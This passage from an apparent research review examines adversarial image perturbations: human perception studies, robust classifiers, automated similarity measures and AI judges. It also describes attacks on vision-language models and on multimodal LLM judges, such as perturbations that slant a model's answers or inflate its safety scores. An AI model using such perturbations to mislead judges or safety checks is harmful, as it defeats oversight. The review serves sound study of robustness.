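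The 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards, and then picked one of the nine animals. At an ℓ2 size of 30, perturbations from the model trained at size 3 led people to choose an animal other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Gaziv and colleagues corrected these figures for random clicks, which they estimated from easy trials with circles and triangles. Perturbations from the standard model had almost no effect.

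Two comparisons show that the size of the perturbations alone doesn't explain this effect. The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports that people got 11.6% of unaltered images wrong and 13.4% of images with random noise of size 30. Gaziv and colleagues also blended each photograph with a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same total size, but this didn't make people choose the target more often. Perturbations of that size made with the adversarially trained model were much more effective than blending at making people see the target animal.

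Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations "low-norm", which may suggest that they are hard to see. Their images are 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. If a perturbation of size 30 changes all of them equally, each number changes by

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077,

or about 20 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. A change that large is usually easy to see. It is low only compared with the distance between two different photographs, which is typically about 130, or with the largest possible distance, about 388.

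An ℓ2 size of 30 is also much larger than standard ImageNet robustness tests allow. A common limit is 4 steps per number, which permits an ℓ2 size of at most 4/255 × 388 ≈ 6.1, about a fifth of 30. So the 90% figure doesn't mean that attacks within the usual ImageNet limit replace one animal with another.

In the supplement's experiment with perturbations of size 20, viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to whether people saw the new animal. A hurried mistake, as in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, someone who studied the picture for ten seconds might call it a dog with a strange pattern on its fur.

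The nine buttons didn't include "none of these" either, which probably raised the 60% somewhat. When Gaziv and colleagues started from pure noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target 70% of the time, although for some animals the resulting images often weren't convincing. But the 60% is still much stronger evidence of a change in what people saw than the omelette choices, because anyone who still saw a dog in an altered dog photograph could press "dog".

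Many of these images therefore no longer show their original class, and a classifier is right to label an image "frog" when most people do too. The invalid CIFAR-10 images in the previous section probably arise in a similar way, since they also come from an attack on an adversarially trained model.

### Why does the source model matter?

An attack alters features its source model relies on, using as small a perturbation as possible. Suppose a standard network recognises dogs partly by their snouts and partly by a faint texture that happens to be common in photographs of dogs. Suppose erasing the texture takes a perturbation of size 1, while painting over the snout takes one of size 20. The attack erases the texture, which changes the network's classification, but people still see a dog because they never used the texture to recognise it.

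When the network is trained on images perturbed by up to size 3, the texture keeps disappearing or showing up on cats, so the network learns to ignore it. An attack on this network needs a larger perturbation, because it has to change the snout, which people also use to tell dogs from cats.

This account fits Gaziv and colleagues' results for different training sizes. Perturbations from the model trained at size 1 influenced people less than those from the model trained at size 3, perhaps because the first model still relied on cues that people ignore. Increasing the training size further didn't help, as perturbations from the model trained at size 10 were somewhat less effective than those from the model trained at size 3. Even with the model trained at size 3, perturbations had to be roughly twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed those of a second network of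 the same kind.

The source model also helps explain why larger perturbations had less effect in the earlier work. Elsayed and colleagues' limit of 32 steps would allow an ℓ2 size of up to 49 in images the size of those Gaziv and colleagues used. But Elsayed and colleagues made their perturbations with ordinary networks, and these raised people's error rate by only a few points. The source model seems to matter more than the perturbation's size, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

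An attack can also use a large perturbation to make an image unreadable to others while the network used to build the attack still classifies it correctly. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* describes a search for large changes that keep a network's answer correct. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 size of 16, the network still classified every image correctly with nearly full confidence, while a different network got only 48.5% right. Random noise of the same size reduced the second network to about 15%. This attack therefore did less damage than random noise, whereas Gaziv and colleagues' did far more. The evidence about people is thin because the study relied mainly on the second network as a substitute for them and tested only five participants.

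Brain data support the same conclusion as Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, though less directly. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses existing scans of people looking at natural scenes and focuses on brain regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. It reports that targeted perturbations move adversarially trained models of these regions, but not standard models, along brain-like directions. Most of the analyses use perturbations that people couldn't detect in a pilot test. However, the scans recorded responses to natural scenes, so the evidence concerns models of the brain and doesn't show that anyone perceived these perturbations.

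### Can people guess what the machine saw?

A separate dispute concerns images that machines misread in ways that look absurd to people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) told online participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently calls a bagel or a robin. These have no original whose class they could preserve, but three of the eight experiments used altered versions of recognisable things: handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with a misleading surface texture.

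Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the percentage of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which ranged from 81% to 98% depending on the experiment. In 2020, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the machine.

| Pictures | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
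|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "guess the machine's label" | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, 8 images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 87% | 73% | 50% |
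| Objects with altered texture | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures can give very different impressions. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those with exactly one. Someone who matched twice therefore counted as much as someone who matched 48 times. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of participants would count as agreeing if they all guessed at random. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on even half of the images.

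The results for digits bear most directly on whether an alteration preserves the class. Participants weren't allowed to choose the original digit, so they had to set aside what they saw. Even then, they picked the machine's wrong answer only 16% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. These results give very little support for a classifier's reading of an altered 4 as a 7.

Agreement was nevertheless above chance in every experiment, and the two groups disagree about why. Zhou and Firestone think that people and machines share some of the features by which they label images. Dujmović and colleagues think that participants used obvious features, such as colour, to rule out the unsuitable labels. They tested this idea in five experiments:

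1. They gave participants four labels for each of ten patterns. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, the other labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also be orange and curved. Agreement was 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With randomly chosen alternatives it was 49.8%.
2. They kept the network's label but changed the picture. Agreement was far above chance for the pattern that looked most like, say, a penguin and below chance for the one that looked least like it, although the network was equally confident about both.
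3. They compared patterns designed to fool ImageNet classifiers with patterns designed to fool digit classifiers. Participants chose among ten labels. They agreed on 26% of the first kind and close to 10% of the second.
4. They generated new static images and asked people which of three contained a given object. Agreement was at chance, and no single image did significantly better.
5. They used patterns that fooled at least nine of ten networks. With random alternatives, agreement was above chance, but with deliberately similar ones it was below chance.

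The result in these experiments depends heavily on the pictures and the answer options. Dujmović and colleagues chose the similar labels by hand to make the task difficult, so 28.5% is closer to the low end of possible results than to a typical figure. Still, the difficult version seems the fairer comparison, because the network chose "volcano" with more than 99% confidence from all 1,000 labels, including "lighter" and "table lamp". People could only narrow the picture down to a group of orange, curved things.

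Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection. In their second experiment, participants chose between the network's top two labels for each image, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob, and still favoured the first. Dujmović and colleagues reply that a network with over 99% confidence in its first label barely distinguishes among the rest, so its second label needn't be the alternative people find hardest to rule out.

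The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking *like* something and looking to *be* it, since a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. They doubt that participants recognised most of the objects, or that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda picture, even when forced to choose. They also acknowledge in the published version, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, that there may be other reasons to doubt that people and machines are similar. If a forced guess matches the machine's answer, the picture may resemble the machine's label in some way, but people can still see a 4 or a panda.

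Zhou and Firestone also proposed the "knowable noise" conjecture. They expect people to judge that an attack's images resemble the target class if the attack makes visible changes, works across different conditions and networks, and targets a system with human-level accuracy. Dujmović and colleagues' fifth experiment counts against a simple version of this, since people could only guess at patterns that fooled nearly every network. Gaziv and colleagues' results are more favourable, because their adversarially trained models produced visible perturbations that carried over well to other networks of the same kind, and people mostly saw the target.

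### Robust models still disagree with people

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adversarially trained models categorize images roughly as people do, which one might infer if perturbations from these models change what people see. The researchers took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures that one model confidently classified as, say, a lion and another as a race car. The pictures weren't made by altering photographs, so they aren't perturbed images in the usual sense. Sixty participants judged 1,008 images, with ten people choosing between the two models' answers for each image.

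The four models matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed or a participant was certain, the models did no better than chance.

The figures near 50% look worse than they are, because the average over the four models had to be 50%. The two models in a pair always gave opposite answers, so each human answer matched exactly one of them. Individual scores could still have been far from 50%, so it is surprising that none of the four models stood out. Reznik and colleagues calculate that a model that shared people's judgments would have scored about 86%, and the others would then have averaged less than 50%.

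A better measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to create the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that resisted attacks better didn't agree with people noticeably more often.

This is compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' findings. Adversarial training controls a model's answers only for images close to real photographs. If someone alters a photograph of a dog until such a model answers "frog", the changes required often affect what people see too. But the training doesn't determine how the model separates lions from race cars in images far from any photograph. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* also describes the wider evidence as mixed, with some robust models behaving more like people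 and others still making different errors.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) looks for images that people label differently. It generates images of digits that networks are uncertain or disagree about, then asks participants which number they see. After excluding 154 of the 400 participants for failing attention checks, the researchers had 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. With only about six answers per image, the figures for any single image are rough, but the collection as a whole can show which images have no clear human label for a perturbation to preserve.

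The training method may explain part of the difference between the results of Reznik and colleagues and those of Gaziv and colleagues. All four models that Reznik and colleagues used to make their images were trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 4 steps. Gaziv and colleagues mainly used models trained with an ℓ2 limit, and found that ℓ∞-trained models were significantly worse at moving people's answers towards a chosen animal. Running ℓ2-trained models on the 1,008 images would help show how much this matters without collecting new human answers.

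## Can automated measures replace human judges?

Automated measures are practical to run on every altered image, and they catch many crude alterations. But none is reliable enough to show that people won't notice an alteration, or that they still see the same class. In SCOOTER, people rated the images from the recolouring attack NCF as the least real, yet NCF came first on a combination of eight automated measures. AI models that answer questions about pictures came closer to the human ratings, and newer ones may do better. However, an attack can cause errors in the model used as a judge as well as in the model it targets.

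### Scoring an image against its original

SSIM, the index of structural similarity from earlier sections, compares two images window by window. It uses the average brightness μ of each window, the standard deviation σ of its pixel values (a measure of contrast), and the covariance σ₁₂, which is high when both windows are bright and dark in the same places. For pixel values from 0 to 1, with the usual small constants to avoid division by zero, the score of a window is

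SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + 0.0001)(2σ₁₂ + 0.0009) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + 0.0001)(σ₁² + σ₂² + 0.0009)).

The score of the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

This formula corrects some of the faults of pixel distances. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 lowers the score to only about 0.97 in a patch of gravel with σ = 0.2, but to about 0.31 in a patch of sky with σ = 0.01. SSIM therefore accounts for visual masking, which ℓ2 does not. It is also less sensitive to changes in lighting, since raising a window's average brightness from 0.5 to 0.61 still gives a score of about 0.98.

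But SSIM can fall sharply when an image shifts slightly. If we move a white stroke on a black background one pixel to the right, an 8 × 8 window that contains both positions scores about −0.14, although people still see the same 1.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares what a neural network computes from the two images instead of the pixels themselves. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, give the formula as

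d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (uₗᵢⱼ − u′ₗᵢⱼ)‖².

It works as follows:

1. Run both images through a network trained to classify photographs.
2. At each layer l, the network has a list of numbers for every position (i, j) on a grid of Hₗ × Wₗ positions. Scale each list to length 1, which gives u for the original and u′ for the altered image.
3. Subtract one list from the other, multiply each difference by a weight from wₗ, square the results and add them up. The weights come from training on people's judgments of which images look more alike.
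4. Average over the positions and add up the layers.

If all the weights are 1, each position contributes 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists. It contributes 0 if the network computes the same features in the same proportions, and 2 if the features have nothing in common.

TOPIQ also compares an altered image with its original, but returns a quality score, so higher is better. It is a network trained on human quality ratings, and it weights distortions according to what the picture shows.

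People disagree fairly often about which of two distorted images is closer to an original. In Kettunen and colleagues' scoring, a typical person scores 73.9%, two versions of LPIPS score 68.7% and 70.1%, and both SSIM and ℓ2 score about 63%. LPIPS is clearly better than SSIM at this task, but the task uses ordinary distortions such as blur, which were not designed to fool a network.

### Scoring a whole set of images

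The Fréchet distance compares two collections, such as all the images from one attack and a set of real photographs. A network turns every image into a list of features. For each collection, we compute the average list m and the covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance is

FD = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this is just the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

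None of these terms depends on which altered image came from which original. Suppose a collection had equal numbers of cats and dogs, and an attack turned every cat into a convincing dog and every dog into a convincing cat. The Fréchet distance would be close to 0, even though every image had changed class.

| Measure | What it compares | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM, LPIPS, TOPIQ | An altered image and its original | Whether people would notice the change with both in view |
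| Fréchet distance | Two collections | Whether an attack's images look typical as a group |
| Second classifier | An image and a list of classes or attributes | Whether the class or a listed attribute is still there |
| Vision-language model | An image and a question in words | Any of the three, depending on the question |

A very good score from a measure in the first row would also suggest that the class and the attributes survived, because people who can't tell two images apart see the same things in both. We can infer little about either from a poor score. The exercise pictures in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, for example, mostly kept their content despite a low SSIM score.

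### Eight measures and the SCOOTER ratings

Fazlija and colleagues compared automated measures with their participants' ratings. They ranked the six attacks on each of eight measures, giving the best attack 5 points and the worst 0, so an attack could score at most 40. One measure, TOPIQ, scores individual images, while the other seven, including the Fréchet distance, compare collections of images. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, rate every image. Each gap in this table is the difference between the average ratings of unaltered and altered images, so a smaller gap is better for the attack.

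| Attack | Gap, people | Gap, GPT-4o | Flagged by GPT-4o | Points on eight measures | TOPIQ's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 1.31 | 29.5% | 17 | 0.097 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 2.44 | 61.4% | 11 | 0.135 |
| SemAdv | 1.98 | 2.71 | 89.1% | 21 | 0.459 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 3.32 | 88.7% | 21 | 0.267 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 3.22 | 90.2% | 19 | −0.057 |
| NCF | 2.72 | 3.31 | 94.7% | 31 | 0.127 |

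The points almost reverse the human ranking. NCF wins by a wide margin, and the two attacks with the smallest gaps come last.

One reason may be that the collection measures respond more to content than to colour. Fazlija and colleagues computed them from the features of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled pictures. Such networks usually train on randomly recoloured copies, so they learn to give a lizard similar features whatever its colour. NCF gives lizards strange colours but leaves them in place, so its images would stay close to real photographs by these measures, even though people looking for signs of editing notice the colour at once.

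The number of images may also affect the Fréchet distance, which tends to be larger for small collections. The attacks succeeded on very different numbers of photographs, from about 240 for AdvPP to about 2,735 for NCF. Apart from cAdv, ranking the attacks from lowest to highest distance also ranks them from most to fewest images. The gap between NCF's distance of 147 and AdvPP's 1,865 therefore probably reflects the look of the images less than it seems to.

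Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 measures that compare single images with their originals, including SSIM, LPIPS and TOPIQ. For each attack, they correlated each measure's scores with the images' average human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the measure ranks the images exactly as people do, and 0 would mean the two rankings are unrelated. TOPIQ had the highest correlation for four of the six attacks, but its correlation exceeded 0.3 only for SemAdv. For cAdv, the highest correlation among the 15 measures was only 0.169.

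These correlations are probably somewhat too low, because the human averages are noisy. NCF's participants gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 different images, so most images had only one or two. Even a perfect measure couldn't correlate strongly with such averages. But noise can't explain the result for AdvPP, where TOPIQ's correlation was only 0.097 even though each image had about ten ratings.

These 15 measures also weren't designed for this comparison, because they score the difference from the original, which SCOOTER's participants usually didn't see. ACA generates a new picture that only loosely resembles the original, so TOPIQ gives it the lowest average score of all six attacks, while people who see the picture alone find it more convincing than most. A measure could be good at predicting side-by-side comparisons and still be poor at predicting how people judge a picture alone.

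### GPT-4o as a participant

GPT-4o rated one image at a time on the same scale as the human participants, with nearly the same instructions. It gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs and negative ratings to about nine in ten images from four of the attacks. But it gave negative ratings to only 29.5% of AdvPP's images. Its average rating for those images was +0.50, compared with −0.52 from people.

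The 29.5% figure understates GPT-4o's performance. It flagged at most 4.2% of the real photographs, so it was about seven times as likely to flag an AdvPP image. SCOOTER evaluates people's ratings by the gap between the average for real images and the average for an attack's images. By that measure, GPT-4o separated AdvPP's images from real ones slightly more than people did (1.31 against 1.11). Its gaps also ranked the six attacks in the same order as people's gaps, except that DiffAttack fell from fourth to last. Six attacks are too few to show that this agreement would hold in general, but the result is much better than that of the eight combined measures.

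At June 2025 prices, GPT-4o could rate 2,966 images for about $4.90. A human study of one attack costs £215 ($293), about 60 times as much. Rating the unaltered photographs as a baseline would add another $4.90 or so, but one set of baseline ratings would serve for all attacks.

Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as a preliminary screen, which seems right. If a model flags 90% of an attack's images and 4% of the real ones, there is little point in paying people to confirm that the attack is visible. If the model accepts most of the images, as with AdvPP, people may still notice the attack, so a human study is needed to check.

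### Are newer models better judges?

GPT-4o is an old model, so its results may not show the limit of what AI judges can do. No one seems to have published a rerun of the SCOOTER test with a newer model, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 test related skills.

*VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on pairs of similar images, asking them to pick the true difference from four options, including "no difference". In 150 of the pairs, the second image was a face with added random noise of about 15 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

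| Model | Added noise | Colour tint over the whole image | Changed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 83.7% | 83.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93.9% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.3% | 57.8% | 26.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 5.3% | 87.1% | 15.3% |

The best models identified most of the colour tints, even though the tints are at most 12 steps, much subtler than NCF's recolouring. But a model's general ability doesn't guarantee that it can detect perturbations. Grok 4.3 got 96.4% of the questions about motion right but missed nearly all of the noise.

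These results are limited evidence about adversarial perturbations, because the noise is heavier than many attacks use and wasn't chosen to mislead a model. Every pair also contained a real difference, so the test can't show how often a model would report a change between two identical images. A judge that always reported a change would do well on this test but would be useless in SCOOTER.

*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) comes closer to SCOOTER's task because its models see a single image without the original. They have to identify the distortion from four options. The best of 18 models was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the average person and 65.7% for people's majority vote. Goyal and colleagues call the models' performance a major weakness, but the best model did about as well as a single human rater. Seventeen of the 18 models have openly available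 weights, so the test leaves out most of the strongest commercial models.

*Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) reports that some models built specifically to rate image quality named the type of distortion correctly only 9.05% of the time. A model may therefore give plausible quality scores without identifying the distortion in an image.

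Advice about how to test people may not carry over to models. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 could recognise AI-generated faces. Gemini's accuracy dropped by 17.1%, to below the 50% expected from guessing, when a real photograph was placed next to the generated one, even though this gave it something to compare with. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should probably test it on both single images and pairs before choosing a design.

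### What happens when LPIPS sets the limit?

Automated measures can also define the limits of the attack itself. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) allows the attacker to change an image in any way that keeps its LPIPS distance from the original below a limit, in place of the pixel distance used in a norm-bounded attack. The paper uses a simpler version of LPIPS, without the learned weights and with a square root over the whole sum.

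The attack maximises

(score of the best wrong class − score of the right class) − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The last term is zero as long as the image stays within the limit. If the search ends outside the limit, the attack multiplies λ by ten and searches again. At the end, it shrinks the change if necessary.

Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack self-bounded when the classifier under attack also measures the distance between the original and perturbed images. A perturbation that causes a misclassification may also distort this measurement. For their evaluations, they measured the distance with a separate network, AlexNet, because its distances matched people's judgments best.

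Those judgments come from an online study. Participants saw a photograph and an altered version of it, in either order, for one second each with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and said whether the two were the same. The study covered seven attacks, each at three strengths, and collected about 14,000 judgments of 2,800 pairs. When the two images were identical, participants called them different only 4.1% of the time.

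For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of image pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet's features. Even the features of an untrained network predicted people's answers better than ℓ2 distance did.

This can be compatible with SCOOTER's correlations, which were mostly below 0.3, because Laidlaw and colleagues correlated the averages of 21 groups, while Fazlija and colleagues correlated single images. If stronger attacks have larger LPIPS distances and people notice them more often, the group averages will correlate well even if LPIPS doesn't help predict which of two images from the same group people will notice. Laidlaw and colleagues also deliberately used strengths ranging from small to large, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Their participants saw the original just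 before or after the altered image, so the task matched what LPIPS measures.

The 0.94 therefore supports using LPIPS to set comparable limits for different kinds of attack, but not accepting a single image on the basis of a small LPIPS distance.

For training classifiers, comparable limits may be enough. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier on images from a faster version of their attack and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes against five other attacks, including recolouring and small spatial distortions. It resisted all five on 32.5% of the images, compared with 12.3% for a classifier trained against ℓ2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The LPIPS limit seems to cover many kinds of subtle change that no single pixel norm covers. But their own attack, limited by AlexNet's LPIPS distance, reduced their classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

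### Similarity measures have adversarial examples too

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so an attacker can search for images that give it the wrong distance. Kettunen and colleagues did this in both directions with 30 photographs:

- They looked for images that LPIPS considers close but people see as different. They took the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy as the limit, then pulled the photograph towards a completely different picture. The result could move about 16 times as far from the original, measured in ℓ2, as the noisy copy had.
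- They also looked for images that people see as nearly the same but LPIPS considers far apart. A small pixel change raised the LPIPS distance to about three times the average distance between different photographs in the collection.

An attack with an LPIPS limit favors changes that LPIPS underestimates, so its images may stay within the limit and still look altered. Laidlaw and colleagues were right to test people on images from their own attacks, because LPIPS could work well on ordinary blur and noise but still underestimate these changes.

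The second kind would make a harmless perturbation look like a large one. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that changing each pixel by at most 0.05 (about 13 steps out of 255) could push the LPIPS distance above 0.5 for nearly all test photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, selected 12,227 cases in which all the human judges had agreed which of two distorted images was closer to the original. They then added a faint perturbation to the closer image until a measure rated the other as closer. They could reverse the ratings of every measure they tested this way, including both learned measures and older formulas written by hand.

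Such measures can be made harder to fool. Kettunen and colleagues randomly shift, flip, shrink and recolour both images many times, compute LPIPS each time, and average the results. The same attack could then move an image only 3 times as far as the noisy copy, instead of 16 times, and the measure predicted people's choices about as well as before.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, use adversarial training instead. They start from CLIP and DINO, two large networks whose features can be used to measure similarity. On a test set of detailed pictures, the two networks agreed with people's choices 82% to 90% of the time. When an attacker could change the original picture by 4 steps out of 255, agreement fell to about 0% to 1%. The adversarially trained versions agreed with people 87% to 91% of the time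 without an attack and 65% to 79% with one.

That is a big improvement, but the improvement depends on the pictures. On small image patches with distortions such as blur and noise, which are closer to what most attacks do, the adversarially trained versions agreed with people about 74% of the time without an attack and only 14% to 24% of the time under attack.

### A second classifier as judge of the class

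None of the distances measures what an image shows. The easiest way to check the class is to run another classifier on the image. Song and colleagues include one in their search for generated digits and faces, as the auxiliary classifier c in their term L₂.

If the classifier used as a judge is also part of the search for adversarial images, its label is weak evidence of what an image shows. The search looks for images that the judge classifies as "3" and the target model classifies as "5", and it will return an image that the judge misclassifies just as readily as one that the target misclassifies. The judge should therefore play no part in making the images.

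Even an independent classifier may share the target's weaknesses, because both probably learned from similar pictures. If an attack on the target also fools the second classifier, the check will reject an image in which people still see a 3. If a stroke turns the 3 into a 5 but neither classifier's output changes, the check will wrongly accept the image as still showing a 3. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits at ε = 0.4, and on those whose human label changed, an ordinary network agreed with people only 51% of the time.

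Attribute classifiers have the same problem. A network that predicts all 40 CelebA labels could check every face in a dataset in minutes. But in experiments by Rozsa and colleagues, faint perturbations meant to change such a network's "Goatee" prediction usually changed its "No Beard" prediction too. Used as a judge, the network would have reported two changed attributes in faces that probably looked the same to everyone.

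A judge's errors also make its percentages hard to interpret. If people see the intended class in a share p of the images, the judge accepts

q = a × p + b × (1 − p),

where a is the share of good images it accepts and b the share of bad ones. Song and colleagues' MNIST study gives p ≈ 0.85 and, for an ordinary network of a different design, a = 0.927. They don't report b. If b were 0.2, the network would accept 82% of the images, and if b were 0.8, it would accept 91%. A researcher who saw only the 91% would think the attack better than it is.

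### Asking the model under attack

A vision-language model can check an image's class without a fixed list of labels, because one can ask it whether a given label fits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, did this for perturbations that slant a model's answers without changing what it says an image shows. For example, a model asked about a share price chart still describes the chart, but more optimistically. The attack works only if the image's content survives, so they needed to check that it did.

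They altered 15 images by up to 32 steps per pixel and asked the model under attack whether the label still described the content.

| Share of "yes" answers | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 69% | 100% | 93% |
| Altered by their attack | 67% | 96% | 83% |
| Altered by an earlier attack | 10% | 30% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves the content of the images. Their results are reasonable evidence about whether the model still responds to the picture, which is the question they care about, but much weaker evidence about what people see. The earlier attack, which was designed to make models produce harmful text, used the same pixel limit, and Zhang and colleagues say that its images look similar to the originals. People would presumably still give those images their original labels, but the models mostly rejected those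 labels.

A "no" from the target model can mean only that the attack worked on it. A "yes" is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model accepts a wrong label, which would be easy to test. MiniGPT-4 rejected the correct label for almost a third of the unaltered images, so it wasn't a good judge even of those.

Zhang and colleagues also measured similarity with each target model's own image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. For MiniGPT-4, unrelated pictures scored 0.535 on average, harmless edits such as blurring or mirroring scored 0.685, and the attacked images scored 0.580, closer to the unrelated pictures than to the harmless edits. But the attack manipulates this encoder, so the low score also doesn't show that people would see a different picture.

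In a third check, ChatGPT judged about 96% of the target's answers relevant to the picture and to the user's question. This check uses a different model, but it mainly tests the answers. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) similarly uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score a model's replies. Its perturbations, of at most 4 steps, are meant to make the model describe a different picture. The scores can establish that the attack misled the model, but the claim that people still see the original picture rests on the small size of the change.

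Using a different, stronger model as the judge reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that small perturbations can raise the scores multimodal LLM judges give images for quality or safety.

The best use of an automated judge is probably to extend a human study rather than to replace it. People label a few hundred images, which gives estimates of a and b, and the judge labels the rest. Solving the formula above for p then corrects the judge's total:

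p = (q − b) / (a − b).

The human sample has to come from the same attack, because a and b can differ greatly between attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' study, MiniGPT-4's value of a fell from 69% on unaltered images to 10% on images from the earlier attack, assuming people still recognise those images.

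## What does looking at an image fail to reveal?

Someone looking at an altered image can't rule out changes that the screen doesn't display or that people don't recognise. In one experiment, a neural network trained on pictures that nearly all looked mislabelled to people still learned to classify real photographs. In another, five breast radiologists each spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered mammograms, and a training session clearly helped only one of them.

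### Changes smaller than one grey level

Most attacks calculate fractional pixel values, but image files store whole numbers. If an attack raises a pixel from 120 to 120.38, saving the file rounds it back to 120. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) calls this gap between calculated and stored images the discretization problem. Carlini and Wagner round every value and count an attack as successful only if it still works afterwards. If rounding makes the attack fail, they change one pixel at a time to restore it. *DMS* (2024) describes a method that rounds each value up or down depending on how this affects the classifier.

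Some attacks are so small that rounding would remove most of them. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, attacked networks that sort microscope images of kidney cancer into subtypes. At ε = 0.0015, one network's AUROC fell from 0.960 to 0.429, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that ε is 0.38 of a grey level, so an 8-bit screen would show almost the same picture before and after the attack. An attacker who had to submit an ordinary 8-bit file probably couldn't use this attack.

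The researchers showed a doctor three image tiles at 50 attack strengths to find out when the noise becomes visible. The doctor began to detect noise made with this network at about ε = 0.19, or 48 grey levels. One doctor and three tiles can't establish a general threshold, and busy tissue hides noise well. Sen and colleagues' participants, who could switch back to the original, noticed noise on the panda at 4 levels, which is still about ten times the size of the attack that defeated the network.

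Medical files can store finer differences than an ordinary screen shows. A mammogram with 16 bits per pixel has 65,536 brightness levels, so one step on an 8-bit screen covers 256 of them. Raising every pixel by 10 levels would change the displayed shade of only about 4% of them, each by one step. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that perturbations of ε = 0.004, about one 8-bit step, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans. A doctor may see no difference in such a scan because the screen barely shows it.

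### What magnification does to a perturbation

Papers often print the perturbation beside the original and perturbed images. It has to be magnified to be visible, and its negative values have to be shifted because a screen can't show anything darker than black. A common solution is to stretch the perturbation until its lowest value is black and its highest is white. This magnifies a perturbation of one step in either direction about 128 times and one of 25 steps about 5 times, so the two can look equally strong on the page.

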